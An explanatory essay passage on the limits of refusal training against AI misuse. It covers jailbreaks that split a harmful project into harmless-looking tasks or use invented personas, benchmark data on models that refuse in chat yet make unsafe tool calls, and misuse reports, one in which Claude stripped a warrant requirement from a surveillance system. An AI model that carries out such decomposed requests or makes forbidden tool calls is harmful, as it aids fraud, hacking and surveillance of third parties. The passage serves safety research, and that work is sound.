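The study's design limits what it can show about real attacks. Participants received the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real offender would have to obtain. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But most were undergraduates with four hours of training in using chatbots, and a more practised user might have got better help. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

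People in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. If the chatbots had refused to help, participants would still have had the videos, which may teach manual skills better than text does. Videos may not replace a chatbot as well for crimes that consist mostly of writing text or code, such as fraud and hacking.

### Harms that no single answer reveals

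Preference training compares answers to one prompt at a time. Suppose a fraud requires ten tasks, each harmless by itself. A careful labeller would prefer the helpful answer to each one, so training would teach the model to do all ten. The labels would be correct, because none of the prompts contains the information that makes the work harmful. A prompt can include a long conversation, but it usually doesn't include the user's other conversations, and it never includes what the user later does with the answers.

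In 2025, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, the hackers divided the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas to get past the model's safeguards. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the model automated 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

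People who defend a network also routinely search it for weaknesses, so a labeller who saw only that request might reasonably prefer the answer that helps.

A model with a high refusal rate can therefore still give a great deal of harmful help. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, which would be a respectable score in many of the tests described earlier. It was less consistent when he split the work into smaller sessions, and he ended up with malware and fake login pages.

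Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who will use it. The same report covers two units linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but it often agreed to build the software they used for surveillance. An interface for a case-management system looks much the same whether a hospital or a secret police force will use it. If labellers rejected every such answer, the model would also learn to refuse legitimate requests from hospitals.

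*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests this by giving a model sets of matched tasks that have the same tools and steps and differ only in the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. A model can't pass both versions by refusing everything on a sensitive topic or by always helping, so it has to use the context. It can learn to do this from a preference pair only if the prompt contains that context, and even then the user may be lying about who he is.

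### Do refusals carry over from chat to tools?

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and take several steps towards a goal. A fraudulent letter in a chat window has no effect until someone sends it, but an agent could both write and send it.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, covering 11 kinds of harm such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. One task is to find someone who makes fake passports and order one. All the tools are simulated, so nothing happens outside the test. Without any adversarial prompt, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%.

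They also rewrote many of the tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions but 50.0% of the agent versions. The three Claude models in this comparison each refused about 7 percentage points more often in chat, a difference of only a few tasks. This suggests that refusals learned in chat carry over only partly to agent tasks, and less well in some models than in others.

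Newer models still vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) ran the AgentHarm tasks on a more recent group of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2, and found refusal rates on the harmful tasks ranging from 35.2% to 94.3%. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, used a different set of 194 direct malicious requests. K2-Horizon refused 58.2% of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8%, Kimi K3 69.6% and GLM-5.2 71.6%. Each of the four refused at most one of 57 harmless tasks.

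*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when a model gets tools. It gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. A tool call counted as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The last column shows how often a model made an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat.

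| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen3 and Llama looked equally safe in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused. Command R looks safest in the last column mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

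The chat and tool versions had the same purpose, but the tool versions named particular tools, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out another possible source of error. In chat, a model sometimes declines an action only because it has no tool for it, so a test that counts such replies as refusals will exaggerate how much safety is lost when the model is given tools.

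Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found a signal associated with refusing, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by making the models stop using tools rather than choose safer actions.

A model can make a forbidden tool call in response to a request and then refuse the request in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When instructed to check that each action was authorised, the models still did this 219 times in about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, about four fifths of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call.

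The test was harsh, since five of every seven scenarios used adversarial prompts. Some of the refusals may also have prevented harm. A model that looks up a patient's records and then declines to show them has broken a rule, but the user still doesn't have the records. A refusal comes too late if the model has already exported the file or sent the money.

### What misuse reports can show

Unlike benchmarks, reports by AI companies describe real offenders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and other fraud. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) adds that some of the fraudsters offered fake legal services. In a larger study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make malware or other tools for attacks, according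 to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Such reports count only the cases that a company detected. They leave out undetected offenders, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. They also leave out people who gave up after a refusal, and so understate how useful preference training is. If the number of banned accounts rises, misuse may have increased, or the company may have become better at finding it.

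The published cases aren't a representative sample of the detected ones either. Anthropic says its 2026 examples are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The typical case may be a clumsy request that the model refuses, or a routine scam that the company doesn't think worth describing.

Banning an offender also doesn't necessarily prevent a crime. An Associated Press article carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. To know whether this prevented an attack, we would need to know whether the users intended to make a weapon, could have made one, and continued elsewhere.

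The reports are more useful as evidence of how refusals fail. In one of Anthropic's Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused a request and then complied after further prompting, while in another it complied throughout many sessions. These cases show that the training doesn't make a model refuse all harmful requests, though it could still prevent a good deal of crime.

### What developers add to preference training

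Developers now use other safeguards alongside refusals, which suggests that they don't expect preference training to stop determined offenders by itself. Some of these safeguards still change how the model answers. Developers can train a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies, which is similar to the training with explanations that Hu and colleagues tested. They can also train it to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing. For example, if a user asks for the fraudulent bank letter, the model might explain how to recognise one. Partial answers help with requests that have both honest and criminal uses, but the model still has to judge which details are safe to give.

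*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gave agents a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse. With both, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing more than 90%, and they still completed 93% and 99% of the harmless ones. The starting rate of zero is surprising, because GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks in AgentHarm. The models may have had no proper way to refuse before the option was added, in which case the improvement is partly an effect of the test.

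A short instruction can greatly increase how often a model refuses harmful tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse malicious or illegal activity, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. The model could evidently recognise as malicious or illegal many of the tasks it had been willing to carry out. The same instruction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 95.1%, but even with it Mistral Large 2 refused only 32.7% of the tasks.

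Other safeguards work outside the model. Classifiers check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic recently introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Account monitoring can connect requests from many conversations, so it can detect a harmful project split across them, which no preference pair would reveal. A company can also limit who uses its most capable models, or for what purposes.

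Cartagena and Teixeira tested the same models with and without an external program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. The program reduced how often personal data leaked into the models' answers, by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7. But the researchers detected no change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The improvement therefore came from the program, though anyone testing only the whole system would have attributed it to the models.

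It is harder to tell which safeguard is responsible when a company reports only the overall result. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period covered by its 2026 report, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the result, but so might differences in who could use the models and for how long, or misuse that the company missed.

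Limits on access can also fail. One group of criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Iranian units had 16 Claude accounts, despite Anthropic's rules about where people may use its models.

Bans can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a report on any phone number. Anthropic banned his account, which stopped him from using Claude for further development, but the platform kept running because it used other AI models on local computers.
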